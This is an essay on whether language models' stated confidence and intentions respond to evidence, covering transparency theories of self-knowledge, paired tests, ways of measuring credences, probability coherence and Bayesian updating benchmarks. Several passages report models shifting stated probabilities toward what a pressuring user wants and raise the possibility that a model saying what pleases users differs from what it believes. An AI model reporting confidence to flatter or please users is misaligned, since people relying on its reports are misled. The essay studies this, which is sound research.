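# Whether AI Self-Reports of Beliefs and Intentions Respond to Evidence and Reasons

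## What it means for a report of belief or intention to respond to reasons

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often make statements about themselves. A model may state how sure it is of an answer, why it gave that answer, or what it will do next. People rely on these self-reports. A doctor who reads "95% confident" may skip a second check, and a programmer who reads an AI agent's plan may let the agent go ahead. How much people should rely on such reports depends on what the reports respond to. A useful report of confidence changes with the evidence, and it should not change because the reader would prefer another answer. Philosophers have long studied how people know and report their own beliefs and intentions, and researchers have recently begun to study the same questions experimentally in language models.

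Suppose a model is helping someone plan a garden party and can book a nearby hall. It replies that rain on Saturday is 70% likely, so it will move the party indoors. The first half of the reply states a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, here 0.7), and the second half states an intention. Now suppose new information comes up in the conversation.

| New fact | Stated chance of rain | Stated plan |
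|---|---|---|
| The barometer is falling | Should rise | Should stand, with more in its favour |
| The user likes rain | Should stay | May change |
| The user offers a reward for the answer "90%" | Should stay | Should stay |
| The hall has another booking | Should stay | Should change |
| The user asks again in different words | Should stay | Should stay |

The user's liking for rain is not evidence about Saturday's weather, so the 70% estimate should not change. It does bear on the plan, since a host who enjoys a wet garden gains less from using the hall. Whether a fact is relevant therefore depends on the report. A report is reason-sensitive when it changes with the considerations that bear on it and not with others.

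### How a model produces a report

A language model is a large network of numerical weights set by training. The network takes in a context, which is all the text so far, including the model's own earlier output, and computes a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each word fragment). A program then picks one word at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the context and repeats the process. The "70" in the party reply was sampled this way. The network may have given "60" and "80" substantial probabilities too, so a second run can produce a different figure from the same facts.

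The first stage of training, pretraining, teaches the network to predict text written mostly by people. Later stages reward some kinds of answer over others, which can shape how a model talks about itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes differences between models of similar ability and suggests that this later training may play a role in them. It also found signs in the next-word probabilities of an internal signal that could give models some basis for judging their own thinking, though only coarsely and only in some contexts.

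Many current models also write a reasoning trace before they answer. The trace becomes part of the context and affects the answer, so two runs on the same question can reach different conclusions. For this reason, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model (a set of weights) from an instance (those weights plus a particular text in the context). Adding a report of a falling barometer to the context changes the instance but not the weights. In experiments with two models, Gemma 12b and DeepSeek 3.2, an observer who had seen evidence from one reasoning trace could usually predict, with some success, an instance that had followed a different trace. Instances of one model therefore tend to share beliefs, at least in those settings, and "the model's credence" is a fair shorthand so long as it summarises many runs.

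### Answering a question about oneself by looking at the world

The philosopher Gareth Evans thought that a person can report a belief by considering what it is about, without looking inward to find it. If someone asks him whether he believes a third world war is coming, Evans wrote in 1982, "I must attend, in answering him, to precisely the same outward phenomena" as if the question were whether the war is coming. Philosophers call this transparency, because the person looks through the belief to the thing it is about. Richard Moran turned the observation into a norm. As Moran (2007) restates it in *Replies to Critics*, the reasons that would justify an answer about the world should also settle the question of what one believes about it.

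In the party example, this means that someone who wants to know whether they expect rain looks at the clouds. The barometer reading can then affect their report directly, without any inner observation, because the process that answers "Will it rain?" also answers "Do you think it will rain?" A model's "I am 70% confident" could likewise come entirely from processing the weather information in its context, and it would still respond to reasons.

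Much of the argument over machine introspection therefore doesn't bear on whether self-reports respond to reasons. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) criticizes claims that models monitor their own internal states, and treats transparent procedures as a separate and less demanding kind of self-knowledge. In one task the paper re-examines, models were given a false statement, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and asked to classify their own internal activity by how strongly the remembered fact (Paris) held up against it. A simple classifier that received only the initial encodings of "France" and "Rome" did better than the models (50% against 46% for Llama-3-70B, and 57% against 48% for Gemma-3-27B). This is a real problem for treating success on the task as a sign of inner monitoring, but it is not an objection to a model basing a report of its beliefs about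 the weather on information about the weather.

Transparency does have a puzzle of its own. Facts about clouds are not facts about anyone's mind, so Neta, in *The Puzzle of Transparency*, asks how evidence about the first could tell a person anything about the second. Alex Byrne proposes an answer in the first half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011). People, on this account, reason by a very short rule:

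> p
> therefore, I believe that p

Inferring "I believe it will rain" from "it will rain" is a bad argument, because many things are true without my believing them. But nobody can reason from a premise without believing it, so anyone who follows this rule reaches a true conclusion about themselves, even when the premise is false. Someone who expects to meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller said so can still know that they expect it. The rule rightly fails for other people, since "it will rain" doesn't imply anything about what André thinks.

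According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), Matthew Boyle objects that the step will not look reasonable to the person taking it, however reliable it is. Moran's own solution is that I may answer a question about whether I believe it will rain by thinking about rain, if I may assume that this thinking settles what I believe. Neta replies that something must give a thinker the right to assume this. That right may be stronger for some thinkers, topics and situations than for others. For a language model, experiments have to determine whether the reasons in the context settle the stated credence or something else does, such as the user's evident wishes. The answer could well differ from one topic to the next.

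Gertler, in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, is among the philosophers who worry that looking outward may produce a new judgement and leave the old belief unexamined. A model that has just computed "70%" may also have held no view about Saturday until it was asked, and whether models hold beliefs at all is in dispute. A before-and-after test is still worth doing, but it may be comparing two fresh answers rather than tracking a change in one standing belief.

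The other difficulty, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia cites Tang's *Transparency and Partial Beliefs*, concerns partial confidence. Byrne's rule starts from a premise the thinker accepts. Someone who is 70% sure of rain does not accept "it will rain" outright, so they cannot start from that. They could start from "rain is 70% likely", but a person can be fairly sure of rain without having settled on any claim about its probability. The philosophical account is therefore weakest for the number in the party reply, which is the sort of report that most experiments on models collect.

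### Evidence and incentives

The offer of a reward for "90%" is a reason to say "90%", and saying it for that reason is easy. Marcus, in *To Believe is to Know that You Believe*, observes that the question "why do you believe it?" asks for grounds for thinking the claim true, not for what a person would gain by believing it. Moran grants that one can assess a belief for its practical benefits, but adds that adopting a belief for those benefits may be irrational or even impossible.

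The same message can contain both an incentive and evidence. If the person offering the reward is a meteorologist who has seen tonight's satellite images, the offer hints at what the images show, and some increase in reported confidence would be justified. To measure the effect of the incentive alone, researchers first have to remove such hints.

Moore's paradox also illustrates the gap between saying and believing. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because to assert something is to vouch for one's own belief in it. Someone who reads the same words off a worksheet isn't vouching for any belief. A "90%" that the user has paid for is closer to reading aloud than to assertion, so it is a mistake to take it for a credence.

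Models respond to this difference, at least when judging other speakers. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models Moore-type sentences from a speaker named Robin and asked whether what Robin said made sense. When Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points for models that reasoned before answering and 40 for models that did not. For an ordinary sentence, the same change raised acceptance by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. Rewording the Moore-type sentence without changing its meaning gives no reason to accept it, and doing so did not make models accept it more often.

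Some of the models named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces, and the answers they gave as listeners did not fit the answers they gave as speakers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences, which means that a model can produce the right pattern of responses by remembering a rule.

### Deciding and predicting

"I will move the party indoors" can announce a decision or predict what the speaker will end up doing. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whom Byrne and Boyle quote, illustrates the difference with someone who says "I am going to fail this exam." When a friend protests that the speaker is not that bad at the subject, the speaker explains that they were expressing an intention, not estimating their chances.

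A forecast of one's own conduct rests on evidence about oneself, such as past behaviour, while an intention rests on reasons for and against the action. Peacocke (2018), in *Knowing Yourself is Something You Do*, accordingly extends transparency to intention by arguing that a person can answer "what do I intend to do?" by deciding what to do. Byrne stays closer to the rule for belief and lets people reason from "I will do it" to "I intend to do it", except when the expectation rests on evidence. The exception covers cases like a marathon runner who knows that the race will wear down their shoes but does not intend to wear them down.

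Suppose the model now reads a log showing that it left its last five rainy parties outdoors, despite having said it would move them. This should make it much less confident in "I will move it" as a forecast, but it can keep the intention, because the log contains no reason against using the hall (though it might be a reason to set a reminder). News that the hall has another booking undermines both. If the party stays outside, the forecast was false, but the model may have genuinely intended to move the party and failed to do so. Since "I will" can express either a forecast or an intention, a researcher has to word the question so that the answer can mean only one of them.

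### Accuracy, sensitivity and stability

Accuracy, sensitivity and stability are easy to confuse in self-reports. A report is accurate if it matches the model's actual state or behaviour. It is sensitive if it changes in the right direction and by the right amount when a relevant reason changes, and stable if it stays the same when only irrelevant things change. An accurate report doesn't have to be right about the world. If a model says there is a 70% chance of rain on Saturday, it can be reporting its credence accurately even if Saturday turns out dry.

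Any one of these three properties can occur without the others. One model might ignore the barometer and adopt whatever chance of rain the user seems to want, but then act on that figure, booking the hall and taking bets on rain at matching odds. Its reports are accurate about how it will behave, but they are neither sensitive nor stable. A second model might correctly raise its figure when the barometer falls, but add ten points for a user who likes rain and book the hall whatever figure it has given. Its reports are sensitive, but they are neither stable nor accurate about its behavior. A third model might answer "70%" to every user in any weather, while its bookings closely follow the forecast, so its reports are only stable.

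*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a real example of a self-report that can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model (the transformer is the usual network design) merely because training taught it the phrase. Lindsey calls the missing property grounding, which means that if the internal state had been different, the description would have been different too. Reason-sensitivity instead links the report to the considerations that ought to shape the state, so the people-pleasing model above could be fully grounded and still be useless as a guide to the weather.

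### The paired test

Because the properties come apart, a single answer says little about any of them. The basic method is to write two contexts that differ in one input, hold everything else fixed, and compare the change in the report with the change that was warranted:

error = (report with the new input − report without it) − warranted change

The reward, the user's tastes and the rewording should not change the stated chance of rain, so any systematic change in response to them is an error. The barometer should change it. Suppose the original 70% took no account of air pressure, and that a falling barometer is twice as common before rain as before a dry day. The odds of rain then double, from 7:3 to 14:3, and the stated chance should rise from 70% to about 82%. A rise to only 72% is too small, and a rise to 97% is too large. Plans are not numbers, so the comparison for them is between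 the share of runs in which the model states the plan with the new input and the share without it.

Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, built a test of this type from 36 scenarios in fields such as healthcare, finance and engineering. Each scenario keeps one claim fixed and comes in four versions, with or without a relevant new fact and with or without financial, social or authority pressure from an interested party. The versions without the new fact still include an irrelevant cue that leans the same way, and the versions without pressure still mention the interested party. A model therefore cannot score well just by reacting to extra text. The scores measure which way a response moved and how far, but do not compare this with how far it should have moved.

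Testing only a model's verdicts can make it seem more responsive to evidence, and less swayed by pressure, than it is when recommending actions. On a scale from −1 to 1, new evidence moved Qwen3-8B's verdicts towards the supported conclusion by 0.35, and pressure moved them by 0.12. When the same model had to recommend an action, evidence had no clear effect (−0.04) and pressure had a larger effect than it had on verdicts (0.18). The models tested were small, so these numbers are a poor guide to the strongest current systems.

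Averages can also hide how a model responds to evidence. On average, evidence moved Llama3.1-8B's probabilities in the correct direction by less than one point out of 100. The model tended to raise its probability for a claim whether the evidence supported the claim or counted against it, so the correct and incorrect shifts nearly cancelled. Its answers also varied by about 12 points between samples of an identical prompt, so a ten-point rise in a single pair of runs could easily be chance.

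Stability needs to be judged carefully, because a model under pressure can move in the opposite direction from the one requested. Guo and Cui tried telling models to resist pressure. For Gemma3-12B, the instruction reduced movement in the requested direction by about 9 points but increased total movement, counted in either direction, by about 7. Some of the compliance had been replaced by movement the opposite way, which is no more responsive to reasons, since a user's wishes are not a reason to change an estimate of the chance of rain in either direction.

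## How a model's degree of belief is measured

A paired test compares two credences, so a researcher first needs a readout, which is a method of getting a credence from a model. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three that experimenters commonly use: asking for a probability, reading the probability of a next word, and counting answers over repeated runs. Economists and decision theorists have long used a fourth, which infers credences from choices with something at stake. These readouts can give different numbers for the same claim, so a finding about "the model's confidence" may depend on which one was used.

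### Four readouts

The simplest method is to ask the model. If it answers "How confident are you that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" with "75%", the researcher records a credence of 0.75. Because the model's answers are sampled, any single one is partly due to chance. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, usually averaged five answers. They also tried weighting each candidate number by the probability the model assigned to it. In one example, "95" had a probability of 0.803 and "90" had 0.179, with the small remainder on 98, 85 and 80, which gives a weighted average of 94. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, but written probabilities still tend to cluster on round values, as Li, He and Li (2026) note in *Beyond Calibration*, so a small but justified shift may not show up. A model trained on human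 text may also just write the figure that a person would typically give.

The next-word readout requires no sampling. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "Fincher directed *Fight Club*. True or False?" and looks up the probability it assigns to "True". This measures how likely a word is to come next, which can depend on things other than who directed the film. A model may tend to assign a higher probability to one label whatever the question, and its most likely first word may not match the answer it would go on to write.

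Repeated sampling treats consistency as confidence. If a model names Fincher in 95 runs out of 100, the researcher puts its credence at about 95%. If it names Fincher in 40 runs, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25, the figure is about 40%. The trouble is that the user partly controls how varied the answers are. The network gives each word k a raw score x_k, and a setting known as the temperature, T, affects how the scores become probabilities:

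p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ e^(x_i/T)

Suppose "yes" is three times as likely as "no" at a temperature of 1, so the model says yes in 75% of runs. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, to 9:1, and yes rises to 90%. Raising it to 2 takes the square root of the odds, and yes falls to about 63%. The frequency changes even though the model and the evidence stay the same. Keeling and Street suggest sampling from all the words at a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, which removes this distortion. But the frequency can still differ from the degree of belief, because the natural reply to a yes-or-no question is the likelier answer. Someone who is 70% sure of rain can sensibly say "yes" every time, and the frequency would then be 100%.

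A researcher can also infer a model's confidence from choices with stakes, without asking for it directly. Suppose moving the party indoors costs $30 and rain on an outdoor party would do $100 of damage. Moving is worthwhile only if the chance of rain is above 30%, and by varying the $30 the researcher can find the point at which the model switches. Another approach is to pay for forecasts. A forecaster who reports a probability x of rain might receive 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. Someone who is 70% sure of rain has the highest expected payment, 79 cents, when they honestly report 0.7, compared with 75 cents for reporting 0.9 and 70 cents for reporting 1.

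Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object that a model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. One alternative is to tell the model which payoffs to act on, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* examines how closely models follow such instructions. A surprising choice could then mean either that the model has an unexpected credence or that it did not act on the payoffs.

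### From the probability of a word to a credence in a claim

Next-word probabilities belong to words, and credences belong to claims. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a link that they name the Minimal Assent Connection. The researcher asks "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of every reply that assents ("yes", "sure", "I couldn't agree more"), which gives as(p). The same sum over replies that dissent gives ds(p). The credence is then

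cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

An invented example shows why the ratio is necessary. Suppose a model has read Saturday's weather information and is then asked whether it will rain. The reply "yes" has a probability of 0.30, other words of agreement 0.06, "no" 0.09, "probably" 0.40, and everything else, such as a remark that an AI cannot predict the weather, 0.15. When asked for a number instead, the model writes "70%".

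| Readout | Calculation | Credence in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Written number | "70%" | 0.70 |
| "Yes" alone | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All words of agreement | 0.30 + 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Minimal Assent Connection | 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.09) | 0.80 |

A planner who moves the party indoors whenever rain is more likely than not would move it based on the first and last figures, but not the other two. Hofweber and colleagues reject using the probability of "yes" alone because it ignores synonyms, and they reject the plain sum because evasive replies lower it.

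Readouts of real models also disagree. Li and colleagues used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct (for instance, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither). For each label, they asked the model separately whether it was correct and whether it was incorrect. The two probabilities should sum to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model run with reasoning switched off, the next-word probabilities summed to 0.74 on average and the probabilities the model wrote out summed to 1.05. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the next-word readout amounted to "no" for both the statement and its negation. The two readouts erred in opposite directions on the same questions, so at least one of them misrepresents whatever credences the model has.

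### Credences that break the rules of probability

Freedman and Toni tested two basic rules of probability on a larger scale. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1, and a claim cannot be more likely than a broader claim that it implies. They used GPT-4o to generate claims whose truth is not settled, kept 517, and gave each a negation, a narrower version and a broader version. One claim was that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people, and its broader version also allowed for equal averages.

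The test covered seven models, none newer than 2024. When GPT-4o wrote probabilities for a claim and its negation, their sum differed from 100% by more than 5 points in 82% of pairs and by more than 15 points in 46%. The averages for the seven models were 86% and 64%, and telling them to think step by step made almost no difference. GPT-4o rated a narrower version of a claim as less likely than the original in only 66% of pairs, and a broader version as more likely in 74%. The seven-model averages were 58% and 72%, and guessing would get about half right.

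The results on narrower and broader claims probably overstate the problem. Freedman and Toni counted a tie as a failure, although giving both claims 70% breaks no axiom. With the weighted-average readout, which makes exact ties less likely, GPT-4o's scores rose to 76% and 83%. Ties don't explain the failures on negation. The prompt encouraged moderate answers, but that doesn't explain them either, because moving both numbers towards 50% would bring their sum closer to 100%.

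In an example from Li and colleagues, a system gives a probability of 0.7 that the evidence supports a claim and 0.6 that it doesn't. Someone who treats these as fair prices would pay $1.30 for two tickets, one worth $1 if the evidence supports the claim and the other worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses 30 cents either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows a sure loss exactly when no single probability distribution fits all of them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies this theorem to models' stated probabilities.

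The same credences, 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, are also less accurate than they could be. If the claim is true, the squared errors add up to 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45, and if it is false they add up to 0.65. Changing the credences to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers these totals to 0.405 and 0.605. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whichever claims are true. Hofweber and colleagues infer that a model trained to be truthful ought to have coherent credences, but that this requirement doesn't apply to a model trained only to predict text, much of which is contradictory.

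Newer models can do much better on negation. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly. When a model does fail, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that its underlying beliefs may violate the axioms, or that the readout may not reflect those beliefs accurately.

The set-up also affects how coherent a model's forecasts are. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) collects related forecasts both in separate chats and together in one chat. Coherence is easier to achieve in one chat because the model can make each new number fit the earlier ones. *Revealed Rationality* suggests keeping the model in one assigned role throughout, since it isn't clear that a model playing a weather forecaster should agree with the same model in another role.

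Probabilities read from a network's internal activity can also be incoherent. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), no model satisfied all four coherence conditions on more than 0.206% of statement pairs in any subject. However, the limits in those conditions were often so tight that a modest error would violate them.

### The case that credence attributions are generally false

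Keeling and Street think that researchers who write "the model is 75% confident" usually mean it literally, as a claim about a mental state. They find it plausible, though unproven, that models have such states, but they argue that the attributions could still be generally false because the methods used to measure the states may not track them. A confidence figure that a model writes is one of several it could have produced. How often a model gives an answer depends on the sampling settings, and even with neutral settings, nobody has explained why the spread of answers should reveal a credence. Keeling and Street also find no satisfactory rule for turning next-word probabilities into credences.

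Among other rules, they reject the ratio behind the Minimal Assent Connection because it discards "probably" and "perhaps", which express attitudes to the claim just as "yes" and "no" do. In the party example, it discards 0.40 of the probability. Keeping "probably" would not obviously help, because there is no agreed way to combine a 40% chance of saying "probably" with a 30% chance of saying "yes". Another problem is that "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can produce different probabilities, and neither wording is more correct.

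Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged replies because a reply like "I am quite sure that p" combines assent to p with a comment on the speaker's own confidence. If that comment helped define the credence, researchers could not independently check whether the two matched. They also hold that conflicting answers to p and not-p are evidence that a model is irrational, not that it lacks credences. One could say the same about conflicting answers to two wordings of the same claim, but this argument supports the view that models have credences better than it supports any particular value for them.

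I think the best reply is to drop the demand for an exact match. Under each of Keeling and Street's rules for next-word probabilities, a model has credence c exactly when the readout gives c, and few measuring instruments are that accurate. Researchers can instead treat readouts as noisy evidence of a hidden quantity and check whether that quantity predicts anything else the model does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* takes this approach and concludes that highly capable models are "usefully described as holding beliefs". Inferred beliefs also tend to predict outputs better in more capable models, which would be surprising if the readouts tracked nothing. This reply supports rough attributions, especially for strong models, but the disagreement between Qwen3.8-27B's readouts shows that a precise figure from one readout establishes little.

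Keeling and Street could still object that a quantity that predicts behaviour may be only a modelling device rather than a mental state. Whether that objection succeeds depends on what a belief is.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the network because researchers can inspect a model's internal activity far more completely than a person's. Their main tool is a probe, a separate program that learns to tell from this activity whether the model represents a sentence as true. They propose four conditions for counting a state found by a probe as belief-like, and a state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

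The first is accuracy. On questions where the model should know the answer, the beliefs the probe reads off should mostly be true, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. But accuracy alone can mislead. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that scored over 80% on common facts, but when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently found something that was merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

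Coherence requires a model's beliefs to be consistent across negations, combinations and rewordings. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be even or odd, so the model's degrees of belief in the two should add up to 100%. The test may not distinguish truth from other properties of sentences, such as being widely believed, because these can be nearly as coherent.

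Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on sentences about cities also works on sentences about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for the researchers' convenience. They also report weak evidence against it from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the internal pattern for truth differed between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

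The last condition, use, is that the model relies on the state when it produces text. Suppose researchers alter the internal state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper into the rain instead of an umbrella, it was probably using that state.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must change properly when new evidence arrives. A state could therefore meet all four of their conditions and still respond badly to evidence such as a falling barometer.

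Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal measurements cannot identify beliefs without behavioural tests. They contrast belief with acceptance, which is treating a claim as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A host might plan as though it will rain, because a soaked party would be a disaster, while thinking rain unlikely. Accepted claims also guide behaviour, span many topics and have to be fairly consistent, so researchers using a probe could easily mistake them for beliefs. Belief follows the evidence and stays much the same across practical contexts, while acceptance varies with the stakes. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe how the model behaves, much as in a paired test.

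### Whether models have beliefs at all

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) calls people who deny that models have mental states deflationists, and people who accept that models have at least some inflationists. Deflationists often argue that models lack mental states because they fail on slight variations of tasks they seemed to have mastered. The paper replies that these failures can have other causes. For example, models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they receive text in chunks rather than letters. People also make systematic mistakes about probability, and no one concludes from this that they have no beliefs. The paper defends a modest inflationism, which holds that it is reasonable to talk about a model's beliefs in the everyday way unless evidence shows otherwise, but that claims about consciousness need much more caution.

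Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) take a middle position in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They find strong evidence that models represent the world internally, but think it is an open question whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. How much each finding matters depends on the theory of belief. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if beliefs and desires best explain what it does, so they require organised behaviour. Representationalists require internal states that stand for things in the world and play the right role in producing behaviour, which Goldstein and Levinstein think is an easier standard for models to meet.

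They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat, since a small change in the prompt can greatly change what a model does. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. The other is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the varying answers, and that what the model says differs from what it believes. On this second reply, the model still has beliefs, but its self-reports would be poor evidence of them.

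Two other views tie belief more closely to what experiments can show. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) draws on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's superficialism, which holds that having a belief consists in showing stable patterns of outward behaviour, whatever the internal mechanism. Grace Helton, whom Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, argues that a believer must be able to revise a belief in response to strong contrary evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this requirement doesn't rule models out just because their weights are fixed after training, since models still revise their answers within a conversation, using what is in the context.

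### Which tests survive if models have no beliefs

Most tests of reason-sensitivity do not require settling the dispute, and Friedman and Duede recommend studying behaviour while leaving it aside. In a paired test, the warranted change follows from the first report and the new evidence, so a falling barometer should raise the stated chance of rain by the same amount whether or not the model believes anything. The axiom tests also still apply, because a company that bets on 0.7 and 0.6 loses its 30 cents however the numbers were produced. Researchers can still check whether stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true (calibration) and whether they predict the model's later choices.

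If models have no beliefs, their sincerity can't be tested, because a test of sincerity compares what a model says with what it believes. Even if they have beliefs, the test needs a measure of belief that doesn't rely on the model's answers. The Minimal Assent Connection can't supply one. Hofweber and colleagues restrict it to "revealed belief" and say that it fails for a model that can lie. Suppose a model raises its stated chance of rain from 70% to 80% because the user likes rain. That is an error whether or not models have beliefs, but asking whether the model came to think rain more likely or merely said so makes sense only if they do.

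## How stated probabilities change when evidence arrives

To score a paired test, a researcher has to know how far the credence should have moved. Bayes' theorem gives the answer. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E, its odds form is

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

The last ratio is the prior odds, the odds of the claim before the evidence. The ratio before it is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds.

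Suppose a model's stated probability of rain is 0.30, and it is then given a satellite report that is four times as likely before rain as before a dry day. The prior odds are 3:7, so the posterior odds are 12:7, and the stated probability should rise to 12/19, or about 0.63. A rise to 0.80 would be in the right direction but too large.

Percentage points are a poor unit for measuring the excess. A Bayes factor of 4 adds 33 points to a credence of 0.30 but only 7 points to a credence of 0.90. Researchers therefore take the logarithm of the odds ratio and call it the weight of evidence. In decibans (dB), a unit that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good and to Alan Turing, it is

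w = 10 × log₁₀(posterior odds / prior odds)

A Bayes factor of 4 is worth 6.0 dB, but the model that answered 0.80 moved by 9.7 dB. The falling barometer in the party example doubled the odds of rain, so it was worth 3.0 dB. Decibans from independent evidence add, so two independent reports worth 6 dB and 3 dB together justify a move of 9 dB. The weight of a piece of evidence is different from the firmness of a belief, which is how much evidence it takes to move that belief.

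Bayes' theorem only constrains how probabilities relate to one another. Conditioning is the further rule that someone who learns E should adopt P(H | E) as their new credence in H. Some philosophers doubt that this rule applies to language models, and its difference from the theorem matters in that dispute.

### Real hypotheses, with evidence revealed item by item

Real laboratory results don't come with known Bayes factors, so *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) compares models' updates with what turned out to be true. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, uses published data on how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants go with which human traits. Each hypothesis predicts the result of a real experiment that the model doesn't see. The model reads up to 16 short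 summaries of other experiments and states a probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers add the summaries one at a time to measure how much each one changes the stated probability.

One hypothesis was that the cancer drug encorafenib increases the activity of a certain gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. The evidence included results showing that the drug had reduced the gene's activity in lung cells and increased it by a similar amount in skin cells. Another drug had no clear effect on the gene in the stomach cells, and three results were unrelated. This evidence did little to settle the question, but the hidden experiment supported the hypothesis.

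In the summer of 2026, Igoe and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both at high reasoning effort, and the smaller open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model's stated probabilities usually moved in the right direction. On average, they rose after a supporting result, fell after a contrary one, and changed little after an inconclusive one.

To find out whether the updates were the right size, the researchers grouped them by weight. If a model is right to move up by 6 dB, then the hypotheses it has just moved by that much should be true at four times the odds of hypotheses that started from a similar credence and barely moved. The slope β compares the two:

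β = change in the log odds that the hypothesis is true, per deciban of update

A slope of 1 means updates are the right size on average. The model overreacts if the slope is below 1 and underreacts if it is above 1. A model that always moved 9.7 dB when the evidence warranted 6.0 dB would have a slope of about 0.62.

Every model had a slope below 1, meaning that its updates were too large. Qwen3 without a reasoning trace had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had slopes between 0.13 and 0.89, which was the best result for a model trained on the task.

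These slopes probably exaggerate the overreaction. Each probability came from a single sampled answer, so some of the change is random. Random changes are unrelated to whether the hypothesis is true, so they bias the slope towards zero. The calculation also leaves out cases where the stated probability did not change, so a model could fail to respond to good evidence without affecting the slope.

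A model can change its stated probabilities a lot without using the evidence well. Across 16 items, evidence moved the probabilities from Qwen3, run without reasoning, an average of 4.4 dB towards the truth. This was the largest shift of any model, compared with 1.4 dB for Claude Opus 5, but Qwen3's forecasts were still the least accurate.

### Relevance, order and combination

Biologists ranked the kinds of evidence by how directly they bore on each hypothesis. For a hypothesis about a drug, results for the same drug in other cells came first and unrelated experiments came last. For hypotheses about which genes cancer cells need, the models mostly changed their probabilities more in response to higher-ranked evidence. For genetic variants, however, every model gave more weight to findings about the same variant and a different trait than to findings about the same trait and another variant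 in the same gene. Claude Opus 5 also gave a lot of weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects, which contain little information about any one gene. Igoe and colleagues accept that these mismatches may partly reflect errors in the experts' ranking. The models' agreement with one another is some evidence for this, but similar training could also have led them to make the same mistake.

The order of the evidence should make no difference, because multiplying the same Bayes factors in any order gives the same product. To test this, the researchers placed one persuasive result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among otherwise identical items. Position had no clear effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5's final credence was 0.27 decibans lower when the result came first, which is less than 2 percentage points for a credence near 50%. Qwen3's final credence without reasoning was 0.69 decibans higher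 when the result came first. A reasoning trace reduced the advantage of coming first by about half a deciban, both in Qwen3 and in a version trained on the task.

The order of evidence has mattered more in other settings. In a simulated trial in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models' probabilities of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compared a language model with a standard statistical method at estimating an unknown function from a few measurements. The order of the measurements could change the language model's final state, but not the statistical method's. The small effects of order in EDB-Bio therefore may not carry over to a long argument or a negotiation.

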